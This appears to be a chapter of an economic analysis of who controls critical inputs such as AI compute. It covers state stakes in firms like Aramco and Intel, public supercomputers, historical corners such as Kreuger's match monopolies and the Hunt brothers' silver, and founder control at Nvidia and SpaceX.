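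An open auction can hand a critical input back to a dominant firm, which can often outbid a newcomer, as in Gilbert and Newbery's model. If a government took over a chip factory and later sold it to the highest bidder, the buyer could be the company whose power it had wanted to limit. A cap on the buyer's market share would prevent this, though it would probably lower the price. A high price doesn't guarantee reliable supply, as USEC's bankruptcy showed.

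### State companies that stayed public

Saudi Arabia has kept control of its oil industry for more than 45 years. It bought the oil company Aramco from its American owners in stages, starting with 25% in 1973 and reaching full ownership by 1980. When it listed Aramco on the stock market in 2019, it sold only 1.5% of the shares. The state and its sovereign wealth fund still own about 98%.

Saudi Arabia did not sell Aramco in 1998, even though oil averaged only about $14 a barrel, or $19 in 2008 dollars. The government in Chang and colleagues' model would privatise at any price below $36.70, though that figure comes from settings for Bolivia, not Saudi Arabia. Saudi oil is unusually cheap to produce, so Aramco stays profitable when prices fall. Aramco also kept professional managers and continued to work with the American companies after the takeover, which reduced the loss of skill that often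 follows nationalisation.

Chile's state copper company, Codelco, took over the mines nationalised in 1971. The military government that seized power in 1973 sold hundreds of companies but kept Codelco. By law, the armed forces received 10% of the company's copper export revenue, so the generals had a strong reason not to sell it. Rent-seeking can therefore prevent privatisation as well as cause it.

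### Government stakes in chip companies

The US government agreed in August 2025 to take a 9.9% stake in Intel. It paid $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, using grants it had already promised the company. The stake came with no seat on the board, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its manufacturing business falls below 51%. This option discourages Intel from selling its factories but gives the government no power to decide which customers they serve.

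The government's influence over Intel did not come from owning shares. Two weeks before the deal, when the government owned none, President Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive resign.

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single "golden share". The share has almost no financial value, but it lets the government veto certain plant closures and the relocation of US Steel's headquarters. Such a veto can give a government more control than a 10% stake without veto rights. Export licences, which require no shareholding, give the US government more power over Nvidia's customers than either kind of stake would.

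The Commerce Department also agreed in December 2025 to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing a new light source for EUV lithography. The investment could eventually reduce dependence on existing lithography technology, but xLight has no finished product, so the stake doesn't give the government control of lithography.

Governments have taken large stakes in chip and computer companies before, and later reduced or sold them. Taiwan's government provided almost half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987 and now owns about 6%. France nationalised the computer maker Bull in 1982 and privatised it in the 1990s. The IT company Atos bought Bull in 2014, and in 2025 the French state agreed to buy back its supercomputer business for up to €410 million. The deal would give the state control of a supercomputer builder that still buys its accelerators from designers such as Nvidia.

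### Public supercomputers

A government can also build its own computing capacity without taking anything from private owners. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that such a "public option" would add competition and guarantee basic access. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic have begun to build one, mostly for researchers.

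| Public machine | Accelerators | Main private suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Solstice, United States (announced 2025) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia and Oracle |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | Nvidia and HPE |
| JUPITER, European Union | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | Nvidia, Atos's Eviden unit and ParTec |

Public bodies have real control over Isambard-AI and JUPITER because they decide who uses them, but they have little control over the wider supply. The three machines together provide about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, if a GH200 counts as one H100-equivalent and a Blackwell chip as 2.5.

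Some newer programmes give private companies a larger role. AMD and its partners agreed in 2025 to supply two supercomputers for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in a $1 billion partnership with the US Energy Department. The companies provide machines and capital, the department provides the site, and both sides share the computing. The European Commission has proposed building up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, using mostly private capital. Public money would give governments a claim on some of the computing time, but their degree of control would depend on the terms of each contract.

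All three machines in the table run on Nvidia chips, so each one adds to Nvidia's sales. Kobrin's finding about changing technology suggests that Nvidia's leverage over these programmes could last, because a government that wants to maintain its share of the world's computing power has to keep buying new accelerators.

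## When control rests on one person

A person can control a critical input by running the company that supplies it, by holding most of that company's votes, or by buying up the input itself.

| Position | What the person can decide alone | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Founder who runs a company | Products, prices and which customers come first, while the board agrees | Dismissal, resignation or death |
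| Owner with most of the votes | All of that, and who sits on the board | Death, or debts that force a sale of shares |
| Trader who corners a market | When to buy, hold and sell | Lenders, exchange rules or new supply |

Prosecution is a risk in all three positions, but an owner's control can survive it. A South Korean court jailed Lee Jae-yong, Samsung's effective head, for bribery in 2017, and the company made record profits that year. He went back to prison in 2021, received a presidential pardon in August 2022 and became executive chairman two months later. His family also kept control of Samsung after his father's death in 2020 left them with an inheritance tax bill of more than 12 trillion won.

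### Ivar Kreuger's match monopolies

Ivar Kreuger, a Swedish financier, ran and controlled the world's largest match business. Some of his companies' shares carried only a thousandth of a vote, so he could raise money from the public without giving up control. In the 1920s he lent nearly $400 million to about 15 governments. His largest loan was $125 million to Germany. Most of the governments gave him a national match monopoly or something close to one, and by most estimates his group came to control more than half of the world's match production.

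Suppose Kreuger raises $100 million from American investors at 7% and lends it to a government at 5%. He loses $2 million a year on the loan, but if the monopoly earns him an extra $5 million, he is $3 million ahead. This is dangerous because the government repays over decades, while investors can stop buying his securities at any time. Kreuger needed new money to fund the loans he had already promised and pay the high dividends that had attracted earlier investors.

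That money dried up after the stock market crash of 1929. Kreuger died by suicide in Paris in March 1932, and his main holding company went bankrupt. Auditors found that he had inflated its assets for years and had forged Italian government bonds with a face value of more than $100 million.

Debt and fraud ended Kreuger's personal control of the match business, but its main company, Swedish Match, survived the bankruptcy. Contracts with governments protected the business for another half-century, and Germany kept its match monopoly until 1983.

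### The Hunt brothers' silver

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oil billionaire, tried to control silver by buying it. By the end of 1979, their family and related companies held more than 195 million ounces, about 15% of estimated world stocks, according to *The Silver Crisis of 1980*, a 1982 staff report from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Their share of the silver available for immediate delivery was much larger. Traders who sold silver futures on COMEX, a New York exchange, had to deliver metal from approved warehouses. Berkovitz (2010), in *Speculative Position Limits and Metals*, says the Hunts and one other group owned over half of the deliverable silver in those warehouses. The two groups also held contracts to buy 122% of the warehouses' total stock in March 1980. Anyone who had promised silver without owning it might have had to buy it from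 these groups at whatever price they asked.

Silver cost less than $10 an ounce before August 1979 and more than $50 on 17 January 1980. But about half of the Hunts' holding was in futures, which they had bought with small deposits. At the end of 1979, a $30,000 deposit was enough to buy futures on 5,000 ounces of silver, worth about $172,000. If the price fell by $6 an ounce, the deposit would be wiped out and the broker would make a margin call, a demand for more cash.

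COMEX limited the size of traders' positions on 7 January. The Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80* credits these limits with ending the boom, but the silver price kept rising for another ten days. A stricter rule on 21 January probably mattered more, because it stopped speculators from opening new positions. The price fell by about $10 the next day. High prices had also increased supply, as people queued to sell old coins and family silver.

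Between 10 and 27 March, silver fell from $29.75 to $10.80. One of the Hunts' brokers, Bache, had to pay $22.5 million a day to cover losses on their futures. The Hunts stopped paying their brokers on 25 and 26 March, when they owed about $1.75 billion, not counting margin calls on futures. They refinanced with a $1.1 billion loan that banks arranged through the family's oil company. In 1988 a jury found that they had conspired to corner the silver market, and both brothers filed for bankruptcy.

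The Hunts had been buying silver since the early 1970s, but the price stayed above $30 for only about ten weeks. Cornering AI compute the same way would be harder, because computing time can't be stored and the planned American GPU futures would pay out in cash.

### What happens when a chief executive is in hospital

It is hard to measure how much a company depends on its leader, because companies often change leaders when they are already in trouble. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) avoids this problem by studying chief executives' hospital stays at 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. It compares each firm's results under the same chief executive in years with and without a hospital stay.

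A 10-day stay reduced operating profit as a share of assets by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average, and investment also fell. Stays by other senior managers affected profit about half as much.

Poor company performance might also make a chief executive ill, or the executive might choose a quiet period for treatment. Bennedsen and his co-authors repeated the analysis using only illnesses that stress does not cause, and then using only the deadliest diseases, for which patients are unlikely to delay treatment. The findings were similar both times.

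The effect was stronger at fast-growing firms and in industries with highly educated staff, and Nvidia fits both descriptions. But the Danish firms were far smaller. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012), an earlier version of the study, puts their average annual sales at about $25 million. Nvidia expects to sell about 17,000 times as much this fiscal year, and it has many more experienced managers who can take over.

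### Huang's three weeks away from Nvidia

*Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November 2026. Mint (2026) reports that he left after disclosures about personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Nvidia announced record revenue six days after the board accepted his resignation.

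Those results are almost no evidence of how Nvidia performs without Huang, because the quarter ended 17 days before he left. The company had also placed its $390 billion of supply orders by then. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, raised the growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%, which is better evidence because it suggests that suppliers and customers were not pulling out. But supply was limiting Nvidia's growth, and the company had arranged much of that supply under Huang.

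Even the following quarter's results could not have shown whether Huang's absence reduced Nvidia's profit. A 5.8% fall in operating profit would have been about $4.5 billion in a quarter, and Nvidia's revenue forecast for the quarter to January has a margin of error of $3.9 billion either way.

Investors reacted more strongly. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 12% in early trading on 12 November, and at their lowest had lost more than $855 billion in value in under a week. Share prices reflect profits expected years ahead, so the fall may show that investors thought Huang was important to them. It may also reflect the scandal itself and a wider fear that AI spending would slow, which Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'* mentions as another reason.

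Some decisions did change quickly. Nvidia said it would stop shipping its Hopper chips to China. It had shipped $2.4 billion of them in the October quarter, and Huang had lobbied hard for permission to sell there. But American lawmakers and Chinese officials were already obstructing those sales, so the company might have stopped anyway. The investor Lior Prosor told Observer that Kress was much more open than Huang about Nvidia's role in financing its customers.

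On 17 November, Huang said he was willing to return, and the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Nanos and colleagues report that he was chief executive again by 4 December. Huang owns less than 4% of Nvidia's shares and could not have voted himself back in, so the board must have changed its mind. Evidently, a founder can greatly influence a board without having the votes to replace it.

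Huang's return also ended the best test of how much Nvidia depends on him. Chris Miller had told Marketplace that the company's market share could slip further after the change of leadership, but three weeks was far too short to tell, especially since Nvidia had already planned its chips up to 2028.

### Musk's votes at SpaceX

Elon Musk is in a much stronger position at SpaceX, which first sold shares to the public in June 2026. He controls about 85% of the votes, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. The public's class A shares carry one vote each, while class B shares carry ten, and Musk holds about 94% of class B. Class B shares can outvote all the others if they make up more than one-eleventh of the total.

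Wang and Binnie (2026) report in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* that only class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that such a rule is uncommon, because boards usually make that decision. Suppose Musk has 94 of 100 class B shares. If the shares he sells become ordinary ones, as is usual in companies with two classes of shares, he could sell 87 and still outvote the other class B holders by seven to six.

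SpaceX's other shareholders can do little in court. To sue, they must together hold at least 3% of the company's stock, worth more than $50 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX sought, and they cannot bring class actions. Public shareholders also lack the power to remove Musk. In 2025 he said he wanted more control of Tesla, which has only one class of shares, but that its shareholders should still be able to throw him out if he went crazy.

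A regulator could still limit Musk's role. A 2018 settlement with the SEC required him to give up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years, though he stayed on as chief executive. If he died, his SpaceX shares would pass to his heirs, and the company's rules would determine whether those shares kept their extra votes.

Other founders have similar power over AI compute. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half at Google's parent company, Alphabet. If Page and Brin agreed, they could choose the board of the company that owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

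### SpaceX's data centres in Memphis

SpaceX's own holdings are large but much smaller than Google's. The company reported 1.4 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier.

| | In place | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| AI capacity | 1.4 gigawatts, June 2026 | About 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027 |
| Chips in Memphis | About 780,000, September 2026 | About 1.4 million by the end of 2026 |

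Musk listed the September chips in a post quoted by Live Trading News. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, they come to about 1.65 million. That would be roughly 4% of the world's AI compute if the total kept growing at its 2025 rate. Meeting the December target would give SpaceX about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, fewer than the 5 million Google owned a year earlier. At the end of October, Musk expected one of the two remaining buildings to open in November and the other in December, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Jumps Overnight*.

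The 10-gigawatt target requires far more money than SpaceX has been spending. At Nvidia's estimate of $60 billion a gigawatt, the extra 8.6 gigawatts would cost about $516 billion. SpaceX expected to invest $35 billion to $40 billion across the whole company in the last quarter of 2026. If it invested $40 billion a quarter until the end of 2027 and spent all of it on computing, it could add a little over 3 gigawatts.

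Going faster would mean relying more on customers and lenders. SpaceX has arranged $40 billion of financing for chips and servers, about equal to all its debt and finance leases in June. A fall in computing rents would reduce its income and the value of its chips, and many of its customers could leave at short notice. Musk's votes protect him from other shareholders but not from lenders, who brought down Kreuger and the Hunts.

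Musk also depends on Nvidia. He can decide who uses SpaceX's computers, but he said in August that SpaceX would build exclusively with Nvidia's chips, so he can't decide how quickly it gets more computers.

### Terafab

Musk's answer to this dependence is Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Grimes County, Texas. SpaceX told the county it would invest $55 billion, and possibly as much as $119 billion, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). Intel, a partner in the project, has said the project's aim is to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power. That is over 700 times the capacity SpaceX had in June.

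Terafab has not produced a chip yet. SpaceX began work on a smaller research plant in Austin in April 2026. It hopes to make a first test chip around May or June 2027 and to start volume production in the third quarter of 2028. Even if the factory opens on time, it will be too late to help meet the 10-gigawatt target for 2027.

In early October, Musk confirmed that he was also talking to TSMC. One possible reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*, is that Intel has a patent agreement with TSMC but Terafab doesn't, so using Intel's technology there could infringe TSMC's patents. *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed the talks on 15 October but insisted that TSMC must run any factory it joins.

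Musk replied that SpaceX would build and run the factory itself, and offered only to sublet part of the site to TSMC. By early November he was reportedly softening that position in new talks about who would operate the factory, how to share the investment and what technology to use.

Musk has enough votes to commit SpaceX to a $55 billion factory even if every other shareholder objects, but he can't make TSMC share its manufacturing skills on his terms. If TSMC ends up running Terafab, Musk's companies will have a more secure supply of chips, but they will still depend on TSMC to make them.
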